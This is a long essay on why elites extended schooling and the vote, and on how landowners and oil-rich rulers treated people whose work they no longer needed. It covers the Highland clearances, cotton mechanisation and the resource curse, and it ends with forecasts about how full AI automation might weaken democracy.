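Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that industrialists supported public schools because they expected higher profits. This would explain why a factory owner would pay for his workers' children to learn arithmetic, which fear of revolution does not. Their argument relies on *capital–skill complementarity*, which means that machines and skilled workers make each other more productive, so an owner with more machinery gains more from a skilled workforce. Each extra year of schooling adds less to a person's skill than the one before, so owners gain more from teaching a million children to read than from giving a few thousand a long education.

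Poor families could not borrow to pay for school, and employers had little reason to pay on their own. Suppose schooling a child costs £10 and later adds £15 to the profits of whoever employs her. A mill owner who schools ten children, and later employs only two of them, spends £100 and gets back £30. If all mill owners pay through taxes, together they get back £150 for every £100 they spend. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that manufacturers who set up schools would be doing it "in order that others may reap the benefit".

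Early factories needed few workers who could read. In 1841 fewer than 5 percent of male workers in England had jobs that strictly required literacy. Galor and Moav think that more complex industry and foreign competition persuaded employers that they needed educated workers. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, Britain led in only 10 of 90 classes of manufactures, and observers blamed its lack of industrial education. Parliament passed an Education Act in 1870, and the share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 25 percent that year to 74 percent in 1900.

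Acemoglu and Robinson cite the same Act as evidence for their own theory, because it came three years after the Reform Act of 1867 gave working-class voters a majority in the towns. Galor and Moav answer that the working class did not have a majority in most counties until after 1884, when the main school reforms were already under way. The dates cannot show which theory is right, because employers and new voters were gaining influence over the same years. A politician could also want schools because he feared the voters. Robert Lowe, who had fought the 1867 reform, concluded once it passed that Parliament must "prevail on our future masters to learn their letters".

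Galor and Moav's more direct test uses the Education Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. Members of Parliament from counties whose industries used more skilled workers were more likely to vote for it, as the theory predicts. But the Act also gave local taxpayers' money to church schools, which infuriated Protestants outside the Church of England and the Liberals who represented them, so the vote was partly about religion. The Act also came more than thirty years after the one that introduced mass primary schooling, the change that most needs explaining.

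The United States does not fit the theory well. Galor and Moav say that American employers had little reason to lobby for schools, because towns funded their own schools and pupils could take their skills elsewhere. Yet 89 percent of white Americans could already read and write in 1870. Employers' support may have sped up mass schooling in Europe, but schooling spread in the United States without much of it.

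### Landowners and the runaway secretary

Landowners gained less from schooling, since a labourer who can read does not dig much faster and may leave. In 1779 Frederick II of Prussia worried that country people who learned too much would run off to the cities to become secretaries. Galor, Moav and Vollrath, in *Inequality in Landownership, the Emergence of Human Capital Promoting Institutions*, argue that this is why public schooling came later where a few people owned most of the land. They found that public spending on education was lower where landownership was more unequal.

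Industrialists and landowners both needed workers, but industrialists wanted to make them more productive, while landowners wanted to keep them from leaving, as Caribbean planters did after emancipation. Landowners' resistance to schooling is therefore good evidence that schooling depended on more than the elite's need for labour. It is weaker evidence that industrialists brought schooling about, since landowners could have resisted schools no matter who promoted them.

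### Schools that taught obedience

Frederick's Prussia had already made schooling compulsory, although it lacked the money to enforce the law. It had little industry and no elections. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan used data on 109 countries over 200 years to show that schooling normally came before democracy. On average, state-controlled primary schooling began almost a century earlier. In three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most children already had access to primary school. Democracy expanded schooling where most children had lacked it, but that was rare, so on average it made little or no difference.

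Paglayan argues that rulers built schools because they wanted obedient subjects. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she found that primary schooling expanded after civil wars in Europe and Latin America. After a civil war in Chile in 1859, the government expanded primary schooling in the rebel provinces to teach respect for authority.

This is a serious problem for the view that early schools were a concession. In Paglayan's account, rulers feared revolt, as they do in Acemoglu and Robinson's, but they used schools to make people less likely to rebel, not to meet their demands. Galor and Moav accept that early schooling served religion, social control and military efficiency, and claim only that industry's needs drove the later expansion. Their account is compatible with Paglayan's, because a school that teaches children to sit still, arrive on time and follow written instructions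 serves both a ruler who fears revolt and a mill owner.

### Quarrels within the elite

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as a single player, although its members often disagreed. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many in the elite gained from a larger electorate even without a threat from below.

Suppose a town has 100 voters and a budget of £1,000. A politician can win by giving 51 of them about £19.60 each, or he can spend the money on a sewer worth £12 to everyone in town. The 51 prefer the cash, so nobody builds the sewer. If the town has 1,000 voters, buying a majority gives each of them only about £2, so they prefer the sewer. The original 100 voters also do better, as long as they cannot be sure of being among the 51, because the bribes gave them £10 each on average and the sewer gives them £12. As cities grew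 and cholera spread, sewers became more valuable, so existing voters had more to gain from a larger electorate.

Party rivalry could have a similar effect. In 1866 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped defeat a Liberal bill to extend the vote. The next year, in office without a majority, Disraeli passed a more radical one, perhaps hoping that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that this was his motive. His Act increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns, where his party was weak, but by only 45 percent in the counties, where it was strong, and he lost the next election. They think both parties considered reform unavoidable, partly because of riots in Hyde Park in 1866, and competed over its details. Their reading is persuasive for 1867, but Lizzeri and Persico's explanation could still hold for members of the elite who wanted better government.

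In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman disputes all accounts in which elites chose democracy. He examined every democratization since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice may help to explain up to about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened their hold on power. This counts against the franchise model, in which elites never miscalculate. It counts less against the idea that pressure mattered, because a ruler who makes a mistake usually loses power only if somebody is ready to take advantage of it.

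### Withdrawing work

Workers could also put pressure on elites without a revolution by going on strike, which withdrew labour that elites could not replace in time. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and the workers' party called a general strike. Within a week, parliament had agreed to give every man a vote, with extra votes for the propertied and educated. In 1902 Belgian workers struck again for equal votes, but the government held out until they went back to work.

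The effect of lost production is hard to separate from the effect of fear that a strike will turn into a revolt. Swedish workers held a large strike for the vote before the reform of 1909, but they also held demonstrations. An earlier study linked strikes to extensions of the vote in 12 western European countries from 1880, but Aidt and Jensen report that the link disappears after allowing for lasting differences between countries or for events that affected them all. The statistical evidence that strikes helped extend the vote is therefore weaker than the evidence that revolutions abroad did.

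Strikes could win economic legislation. In 1912 nearly a million British coal miners stopped work, and within about five weeks Parliament had passed a law on minimum wages in the mines. Factories, railways and ships all ran on coal, and nobody could train a million new miners in a month. In 1981 the American government withstood a strike by air traffic controllers, who had also seemed irreplaceable. It kept most flights going with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 strikers.

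In the bakery, a strike by all five bakers costs the owner her £90,000 a year, or about £1,730 a week. If she could immediately rent machines that do the same work for 10 percent more than the bakers' wages, the strike would cost her about £290 a week. If the machines cost the same as the bakers, the strike would cost her nothing.

When automation is nearly complete, the few people still doing essential work could briefly gain power by striking, but they would have little reason to strike on anyone else's behalf.

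### When machines can do the work

Employers' interest in schooling could fade while they still need workers. Early British factories needed many workers but did not need them to be able to read. In late 2026, AI is most useful in office work, which takes years of schooling, while robots can do hardly any physical work more cheaply than people can. If this pattern lasts, employers may still need people to lift, clean and repair things but see less profit in educating them. Education that helps people direct AI could become more valuable for a time. But capital–skill complementarity ends for any skill that machines have themselves, because the machines no longer make workers with that skill more profitable.

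Schools might well survive, since parents and voters want them for other reasons. Rulers might want them too, if Paglayan is right, because people without jobs can still rebel. The elite would still want clean water and protection from epidemics, so part of Lizzeri and Persico's argument would hold. Strikes would lose their force in one trade after another as machines became able to do the work.

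People without jobs can still threaten revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, expect the threat to be greatest when people have little income to lose, as in a recession. Some evidence for this comes from Africa, where droughts led to riots. According to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), the riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. A farmer whose harvest has failed has no work to withdraw. England's threshers also had little bargaining power in 1830, when machines were already replacing them, but they still frightened voters into supporting reform.

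In the franchise model, full automation would change each side's motives. Suppose output stays the same, but all of it goes to the rich families, who own the machines. A revolution would still destroy 46 percent of output.

| | Poor families have jobs | Machines do all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Poor family's income under elite rule, no tax | 10 | 0 |
| Poor family's income after a revolution | 12 | 12 |
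| Its gain from revolting | 2 | 12 |
| Lowest permanent tax that would prevent a revolt | 20% | 60% |
| Yearly cost of that tax to a rich family | 18 | 108 |

The poor have six times as much to gain from revolting, so the rich have to give up six times as much to prevent a revolt peacefully. If taxes still could not exceed 40 percent, even giving the poor the vote would not prevent one. Real people may ask for less than the poor in the model, who compare their income with everything they could seize. A comfortable income might satisfy most people, and the rich could easily afford to provide it if machines made output grow.

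The model also assumes that a revolt would succeed, which is much less certain if machines can replace soldiers and police. In Aidt and Jensen's comparison, the elite is more likely to use force when repression costs less or democracy costs more. People without jobs would also lose the workplaces and unions through which they have often organised, though the Swing rioters had no union and spread their revolt along the roads.

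Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, gives another reason to expect the threat of revolt to fade. In his model, people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and they then get used to being poorer, so the chance of revolt passes after about four to nine years. Personalised news feeds also make it harder for people to know that others share their anger. The estimate depends on how quickly people adapt, and the rate he uses may be too fast for mass unemployment, since surveys generally find that people who lose their jobs stay unhappy for years.

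If revolts became possible only rarely, the elite's promises of income would be worth less, for the same reason as in the original model. The vote would then matter more, and most people in rich countries already have it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take it back, because doing so becomes difficult once parties have formed. But in 1850 the French assembly took the vote away from 2.8 million men. Louis Napoleon restored it after seizing power the following year, then had officials manage elections so closely that the vote hardly restrained him for years. He had still needed thousands of soldiers willing to obey him on the streets of Paris to seize power.

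## Owners who no longer needed the people on their land

Landowners have several times found that they would earn more from their land without most of the people living on it. Their responses are the closest historical precedent for what owners might do after full automation, since no ruling group has yet had machines that could do everything.

### Unneeded, or in the way

Wright used "exploitation" for cases in which one group lives off the work of the people it deprives, and so needs them to stay alive and keep working. He contrasted it with "nonexploitative economic oppression", or exclusion for short, in which one group gains by keeping another away from a resource such as land but does not live off the other group's work. The group doing the excluding would gain if the people it excludes disappeared.

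Wright illustrated this with two groups of European settlers. Both took land from the people who already lived on it, but settlers in South Africa also relied on those people's work, first as tenant farmers and farm labourers and later as miners. Settlers in North America did not rely on Native Americans' work, and so, in his account, they could respond to resistance with genocide. The sociologist Aage Sørensen objected that the interests of settlers and Native Americans clashed whether or not the settlers used their labour, so the distinction added nothing. Wright answered that both relations are hostile, but only exploiters have to restrain themselves, because they need the other group's work.

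Historians would qualify both halves of the contrast. For two centuries, Europeans in North America did need Native Americans, as fur trappers and as allies in wars against other Europeans. The relative size of the populations also mattered. Disease had killed a large share of Native Americans, while Africans so outnumbered white South Africans that whites could hardly have removed them even if they had not wanted African labour. Needing people's work has not always protected them, either. Ranchers in California used forced Native labour, yet killing, hunger and disease cut the state's Native population from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 by 1870. In 1904 a German general in what is now Namibia ordered his troops to kill the Herero or drive them out, although the colony's governor had protested that the settlers needed them as labourers. Berlin withdrew the order after two months, but most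 of the Herero died.

Wright's contrast therefore describes motives better than it predicts outcomes. It also applies only to people who occupy something that others want. The planters who left the Virgin Islands no longer needed their former slaves, but they no longer wanted the land either, so they had no reason to drive anyone off it.

### Sheep in the Highlands

Until the middle of the 18th century, a chief in the Scottish Highlands measured his strength partly in fighting men. He let his land through middlemen, often relatives, who served as his officers in war. The tenants owed him military service as well as rent, and they believed this gave them a right to stay on clan land, although the courts never recognised it. After a Highland army lost the battle of Culloden in 1746, Parliament disarmed the clans and abolished the chiefs' courts. The chiefs became ordinary landlords who no longer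 needed a private army.

But the British state still wanted Highland soldiers. Landowners who raised regiments gained money, officers' commissions for their relatives and favour in London. Many promised land to families that supplied a son. As late as August 1800, the 93rd Regiment of Foot mustered in Strathnaver, a valley on the Sutherland estate, before leaving for the wars with France, according to Undiscovered Scotland. Recruiting gave landowners a reason to keep tenants for half a century after the clans had stopped fighting.

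Meanwhile sheep were becoming more profitable. Britain's textile mills paid well for wool, a few shepherds could manage thousands of animals, and one sheep farmer with capital was more likely to pay his rent than dozens of poor families. The sheep could graze the hills in summer, but in winter they needed the sheltered low ground where the tenants lived and grew their food.

On the Strathy estate, on the north coast of Sutherland, 18 families together paid £185 a year for land in the upper valley. A sheep farmer replaced them and paid £400. The landowner gained £215 a year, or almost £12 for each family, which was more than each had been paying in rent. He could have given every family £10 a year to leave and still have gained, but he had no obligation to do so.

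The largest removals took place on the estate of the Countess of Sutherland and her husband, the Marquess of Stafford, which covered about 1.5 million acres. Richards, a historian of the clearances, writes that the plan was to move people from the interior valleys to new settlements on the coast and give the mountains to sheep farmers. Patrick Sellar, a lawyer who helped manage the estate, was also a sheep farmer. In 1813 the people of Kildonan resisted for more than six weeks and won some concessions. The next year Sellar cleared part of Strathnaver so harshly that he was tried for culpable homicide, but a jury acquitted him in 1816.

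Undiscovered Scotland says the estate cleared about 15,000 people between 1811 and 1821, but historians more often estimate 6,000 to 10,000. Most of them did not go far at first, and the county's population barely changed, from about 23,600 in the 1811 census to 23,800 in 1821. The plots they got on the coast were too small to live on, so they had to fish as well. At Portskerra, 29 families already shared 23 acres of arable land when landowners added 11 more families, leaving each with a little over half an acre. About a hundred people from Kildonan sailed to the Red River in what is now Canada, where they settled on land that Native Americans were using.

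The clearances began while Britain was still at war, but the army's need for men did not protect the tenants. The landowner decided who stayed on the land, and by then she valued a sheep farmer's rent more than another regiment.

On the coasts and islands further west, landowners' attitudes to their tenants could change quickly with their need for labour. During the wars, landowners there made large profits from kelp, a seaweed that their tenants gathered and burned to make alkali for glass and soap. They wanted as many tenants as possible, and to keep them from leaving, they lobbied for the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which sharply raised the cost of emigrating. When peace brought back cheap foreign alkali, the price of kelp collapsed, and after the potato crop failed in 1846, some of the same estates expelled tenants and paid to send them away. Between 1848 and 1851, John Gordon of Cluny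 shipped nearly 3,000 people from his islands to Canada.

Wright expected people who exclude others to justify themselves to their own side, since they do not need the cooperation of those they exclude. The Sutherland estate fits this well. Its chief agent, James Loch, published a long defence of the removals in English, which many of the tenants could not read. Sellar compared the tenants to Native Americans facing colonists. Harriet Beecher Stowe, the American anti-slavery novelist, visited in 1853 and praised the owners in print. Donald Macleod, from Strathnaver, answered her with *Gloomy Memories of the Highlands*. According to the National Library of Scotland's *1814-20*, he was angry and writing long afterwards, but other evidence corroborates the kind of events he described.

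Highland tenants gained legal protection only after most of them got the vote in 1884. They had already been refusing to pay rent and occupying sheep farms, and in 1885 they elected several members of Parliament of their own. The Crofters Act of 1886 gave them secure tenure and fair rents, about 70 years after the people of Strathnaver were evicted.

### Enclosure in England

In 1750 more than a third of English parishes still had land that was not private property in the modern sense, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Villagers farmed scattered strips in large open fields and shared a common, where many of the poor kept a cow or gathered firewood. Enclosure replaced these rights with separate private farms. It had once required everyone's agreement, but from about 1700 the owners of three-quarters of the land by value could ask Parliament to impose it (NBER, *Enclosure of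 Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*), so one large landowner could overrule a hundred villagers.

*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) studies the enclosures that Parliament approved between 1750 and 1830. Landowners may have enclosed the most promising land first, so the study relies on a feature of the parliamentary process that affected which parishes were enclosed but should not itself have affected harvests. It finds that enclosure raised both crop yields and inequality in landholding. One version put the gain in wheat yields at 44 percent. Robert Allen had earlier found that enclosure raised output only slightly and mostly increased inequality, so the size of the gain remains in dispute.

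Both sides agree that enclosure increased inequality. Some common rights were hard to prove, and others earned no compensation. Small owners also had to pay their share of the legal and fencing costs, and some had to sell. A Cato Institute article on the study cites earlier research on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in enclosed parishes and did not change in the others.

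It is less clear whether enclosure drove people off the land. In a 2021 draft, Heldring and colleagues reported that enclosed parishes had fewer people and a smaller share of them in farming, but the summaries of later versions leave this out. Owners who turned ploughed fields into pasture needed fewer workers, as in the Highlands, but those who kept growing grain still needed people to plough, harvest and plant the new hedges. There, a family that had lost its cow and firewood to enclosure depended more on wages. Some supporters of enclosure openly welcomed this because it would make labourers work more regularly. In Emerson's terms, these owners still depended on labourers but had left them with worse alternatives.

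Unlike Highland tenants, the English poor could also claim support from their parish when they could not find work. Each parish had to support its own poor out of a tax on property. This saved many labourers from hunger, but it gave landowners a reason to want fewer of them around. Some pulled down cottages so that their labourers would live, and claim relief, in the next parish.

### Cotton before the machine

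After the American Civil War, planters in the South needed black workers for cotton as much as they had under slavery. They used their political power to make it a crime to hire away another planter's workers, or to be unemployed and homeless. They also offered their own workers loans, medical care and protection from white violence. Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, treat this arrangement as an unwritten contract. A planter could not watch every family in every field, and losing workers before the harvest was expensive. Workers without civil rights needed a powerful patron, and the risk of losing his protection gave them a reason to stay and work hard.

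In the spring of 1927, the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, use the flood to study what planters did when workers left. The Red Cross put 45 percent of the black population of the flooded areas into refugee camps, which local planters effectively controlled. A pass system returned workers to their planters, and guards whipped people caught trying to escape. But the abuse destroyed the planters' reputation as protectors, and the flood had already uprooted families who might otherwise have stayed.

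Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded counties with similar ones nearby that stayed dry. By 1930 the black share of the population had fallen by about 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the dry ones, and it did not recover. Black residents of flooded counties were 18 percentage points more likely to have left the state, while white residents were not significantly more likely to have left. By 1940 the flooded counties had between 46 and 81 percent more farm machinery and equipment, depending on how the comparison adjusts for geography.

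The planters seem to have done more than replace what the water had ruined, because the gap in equipment grew over decades instead of appearing at once and closing, and they also replaced their mules. Counties near other southern rivers, which had not flooded, showed no similar change. By the later decades, however, other differences between the counties could have contributed to the gap.

The value of farmland did not jump after the flood, so planters do not seem to have expected to profit from the change. They turned to machines because their workers had gone.

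### Cotton after the machine

For years, planters kept people on the plantations because they needed them to pick the cotton. Tractors could prepare the ground well before the 1930s, but planters who kept families all year for the harvest saved little by using tractors in spring. International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical picker in 1948, but planters still needed people to thin and weed the crop until chemicals replaced that work in the late 1950s.

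Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, estimated what it cost to harvest a pound of cotton, adjusted for inflation:

| Region | Machine, 1949 | By hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | By hand, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9¢ | 13.1¢ | 3.3¢ | 10.5¢ |
| Mississippi Delta | 9.4¢ | 11.8¢ | 5.6¢ | 7.7¢ |
| Southeast | 11.1¢ | 10.7¢ | 8.0¢ | 8.5¢ |

Grove and Heinicke attribute the end of hand picking mainly to falling demand for workers. In their simplest estimates, cheaper machines account for more than half of the decline. A federal programme that paid farmers to take land out of cotton also had a large effect. The shares vary a good deal with the method. Earlier research had concluded that better-paid factory jobs drew most of the pickers away. That is difficult to reconcile with the real pay for picking, which fell by 31 percent between 1949 and 1964, because planters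 short of pickers should have had to pay the remaining ones more.

The federal government helped pay for mechanisation but rejected proposals to retrain or relocate the workers. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked on a cotton farm, remembered when the mechanical pickers arrived: "That was the time we was told to leave the farm." Facing South reports that the number of black farm operators in the South fell by 68 percent between 1959 and 1969.

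### Why planters stopped blocking welfare

Alston and Ferrie argue that mechanisation also changed national politics. A federal pension or unemployment benefit would have given workers some of what planters gave them, and made them less loyal to the planters. The South had in effect only one party, so its members of Congress kept their seats for decades and rose to chair powerful committees. They helped keep farm workers out of Social Security, the national pension and unemployment system, when it began in 1935. Once machines could pick cotton, planters no longer gained from paternalism, and southern members allowed the welfare programmes of the 1960s to pass.

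The historian J. Morgan Kousser, in a review published by the Independent Institute, did not find this wholly persuasive. He notes that Congress brought farm workers into Social Security in three steps between 1950 and 1956, before most planters had mechanical pickers. Nobody knows how generous paternalism was, and a wish for low wages could explain much of the opposition to welfare. Nearly 40 percent of black adults in the South had registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which gave politicians another reason to change. Kousser's dates are a real problem for the claim that mechanisation was the main cause, but less of one for the claim that planters had opposed welfare because they wanted dependent workers.

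Events in the South itself also suggest that planters had not become more generous. Ballantyne (2023), in *Moderate Southern Senators, Hunger, and Welfare in the Long 1960s*, notes that most of the benefits of the new antipoverty programmes went to northern cities, which encouraged black southerners to move there just as they threatened to win power in plantation counties. de Jong (2016), in *Who Lost the War on Poverty?*, writes that southern leaders restricted welfare and did little about unemployment, hoping that jobless workers would leave and weaken the black vote. Within about twenty years, these leaders had gone from needing black workers to wanting them gone because their votes threatened the leaders' power, much as Highland landlords had wanted tenants gone to make room for sheep.

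But the vote also helped those who stayed. In September 1969, eight of the 24 senators from the South and Kentucky backed a more generous version of food stamps, which help poor families buy food. One of the eight, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, had quietly sought black votes the year before. Most southern senators opposed the change, and even the southerners who supported it rejected a guaranteed income.

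### Somewhere else to go

| People displaced | Work elsewhere | Vote at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Americans on the frontier | Very little | No | Killing, and confinement to reservations |
| Highland tenants | Fishing and kelp, later cities and colonies | Hardly any | Poverty on the coast, then emigration |
| English villagers | Farm labour and growing towns | Hardly any | Loss of common rights, more dependence on wages |
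| Black cotton workers who left before 1950 | Northern industry | Only after moving north | Higher pay, in the lowest jobs |
| Black cotton workers displaced later | Cities that were losing factory jobs | In the South, mostly after 1965 | Unemployment, with some welfare |

The people who did best moved to places where employers wanted them. Farm improvement in the Scottish Lowlands displaced thousands of tenants and labourers between 1760 and 1830, but new industrial towns were often within walking distance, and the episode is much less notorious than the Highland Clearances. The historian Eric Foner (2017), reviewing Sidney Nathans's *A Mind to Stay*, writes that more than a million black Americans moved from the rural South to northern industrial cities between 1910 and 1930. These migrants earned more than they had in the South, though Chapel cites research showing that their arrival lowered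 the pay of black workers already in the North.

Votes usually helped later and more slowly. The Crofters Act protected people who still had land, and food stamps fed people who had already lost their work, but neither gave anyone back a farm. The comparison is rough because these groups also differed in race, wealth and century, and the people who moved early may have been the ones best able to find work.

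In almost every case, labour was still in demand elsewhere. When landowners in Sutherland no longer needed their tenants, shipyards in Glasgow and farms in Canada still needed workers. Under full automation, employers everywhere could replace people at about the same time, so moving would not help. Displaced people may therefore fare worse than these precedents suggest.

They may also overstate it, because most of these people were poor tenants who couldn't vote and lived on land that richer people wanted. Most adults in rich countries can vote, and many own their homes. Owners of machines would also have less reason to remove people they simply didn't need, unless they resented paying taxes to support them or wanted the land or energy those people used, as Barnett's model suggests they eventually might.

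## Rulers who live on oil, and the forecast that AI income will work the same way

The landowners who cleared Sutherland no longer needed their tenants, but they lived under a government that still needed taxpayers and soldiers. A ruler with enough oil needs fewer taxpayers because he can pay his officials and police from oil sales. Oil production also employs few people, and sometimes many of them are foreign. Political scientists call such a country a *rentier state* because it lives on income, such as oil revenue, that does not come from taxing its people's work. Several forecasts about AI compare future governments with these states because machines might give any government the same kind of income.

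### What oil changes

Suppose a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce, including a normal profit on the equipment, and sells for $70. The remaining $60 is *rent*, and a government that owns the oil can take nearly all of it. The government can therefore avoid much of the bargaining with taxpayers that Tilly described.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil could keep a country undemocratic. People who pay little tax may care less about how the government spends its money. The government can use oil money to buy support with jobs and subsidies, keep social groups from becoming independent of it, and hire more police. Oil can also make a country rich without giving its people the specialised skills that give workers more bargaining power in industrial countries.

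Governments with oil may also have less reason to fund schools. Suppose schooling a child costs the state £100 and raises her lifetime earnings by £400. A state that taxes earnings at 30 percent gets back £120, a profit of £20. A ruler with oil could make the same profit, but he can afford to do without it, and he may prefer to because taxpayers ask questions and educated people are better at organising. Under full automation, schooling would no longer make people's work more valuable, so there might be no profit to collect.

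### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10, and found that countries that relied more on oil exports scored lower five years later than their income, religion and earlier score would predict. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower because of it. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because crops take many workers to grow and bring less money to the government.

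His model also predicts what would happen if a country of 20 million people discovered an oil field worth $10 billion a year:

| Income per person before the discovery | Oil as a share of output afterwards | Change in democracy score |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | 38% | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | 23% | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | 6% | −0.16 |

Ross notes that large oil discoveries did no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States, which matches the small effect in the last row. But the model would produce this pattern even if rich democracies had no special protection, because the same oil field makes up a much smaller part of a richer economy.

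Ross was less successful at showing how oil does its damage. The estimated effect of oil fell by 17 percent when he allowed for how much governments taxed their people, by 7 percent when he allowed for government spending, and by 6 percent when he allowed for military spending, so most of the effect remained unexplained. He also reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he used a method that removes lasting differences between countries, such as their culture and geography.

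Ten years later, those lasting differences were central to a dispute over the *resource curse*, the harm that oil and minerals supposedly do to the countries that have them. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that countries with oil might be undemocratic for other reasons, and that a badly governed country might depend on oil because little else can develop there. They therefore followed countries through time, using data going back as far as 1800.

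*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) summarises their results, which looked bad for the theory. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only 8 tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Another 19 tended to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. In a separate analysis of 163 countries, higher oil income went with more democracy.

Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion about recent decades. They argued that a country's own history cannot show how oil affected its democracy. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 30 to 40 out of 100 as its oil income grows, while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 30 to 60. A graph of the oil state alone would show oil income and democracy rising together, even though its score might have been 20 points higher without oil.

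They also pointed out that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced $100 worth per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

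From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil production became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with more than $500 of oil per person as producers.

The size of the effect is less certain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. Andersen and Ross think such figures are too low because they include democracies, where other studies find that oil has no effect on average. They also admit they cannot prove that government control of the oil caused the change.

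Their reply is convincing about the country histories, which had no comparison group. But it relies heavily on one episode, the spread of democracy in the 1980s and 1990s, which many oil-rich autocracies missed. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) argues that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. That evidence is not enough to support a forecast that AI will undermine established democracies.

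### Norway, Botswana and the Gulf

When Norway found oil in 1969, it already had strong unions, voters who were used to paying tax, and a parliament that controlled public spending. Most Norwegians still work in other industries and pay tax on their wages, so the government has the usual reasons to educate them and keep them healthy.

Botswana was far poorer. It tops Ross's list of countries that relied on non-fuel minerals, with exports of those minerals worth 35 percent of GDP. Prospectors found a large diamond deposit there in 1967, a year after independence, when the country already had an elected government. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson give some of the credit to older Tswana institutions, which let people criticise their chiefs at public assemblies. After a slump in diamond sales, the party that had governed since independence lost the 2024 election and handed over power.

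In both countries, limits on the government came before the resource income. Such limits can fail. Venezuela had held competitive elections for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and he and his successor used oil money to strengthen their hold on power while they dismantled the country's democracy.

The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on citizens whose work they hardly need. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about a tenth of residents are citizens, and foreigners do nearly all private-sector work. Yet citizens receive free schooling and health care, and many have well-paid government jobs.

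*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109.

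Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that Oman's ruler had more to fear. When Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, Marxist rebels held much of the province of Dhofar, and he had to win over people who might have joined them. Saudi Arabia's king responded similarly to the Arab uprisings of early 2011, announcing about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Fear is probably not the only reason for this generosity, since Gulf rulers have kept paying in quiet years too.

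The Gulf economies would stop without foreign workers, but these workers get far less than citizens because employers can recruit replacements from poorer countries and governments can deport anyone who strikes. Many citizens live comfortably, but this has not given them control over their governments. Kuwait had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years.

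### Three forecasts

In a 2021 essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel predicted that democracy would probably recede within the next several centuries. For about 5,000 years nearly all states had been dictatorships, and democracy had been spreading for only about 200. Other trends had reversed after a couple of centuries, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe. He gave odds of about four in five that in a thousand years, if people and states still exist, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies.

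That record is weak evidence, because Garfinkel listed a few trends that reversed and a few that lasted, such as the spread of Christianity, without counting how common each kind was. His argument about causes is better. It starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites conceded the vote because they feared revolt. Industry made voters less of a threat to rich people's property, since a car factory is harder to divide up than a landed estate. It also made it harder to refuse ordinary people the vote, because they lived in cities and served in mass armies.

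Garfinkel expects automation to reverse both changes. Most people would depend on welfare payments and might demand far more redistribution, while strikes and refusals to serve would lose their force. He describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and widespread automation, in which democracy can flourish. His argument gives a good reason why elites in an automated economy might not grant the vote, but a weaker reason to expect them to succeed in taking it from people who already have it.

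Drago and Laine base their forecast on oil states. They use the term *intelligence curse* to mean that governments and companies with AI that can do people's work will lose their incentive to invest in people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the government would have no financial reason to fund schools. AI companies would collect rents from the whole economy, and governments would live on taxes from those companies. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than oil's, because AI does not run out and could also replace the people who run the government and the army.

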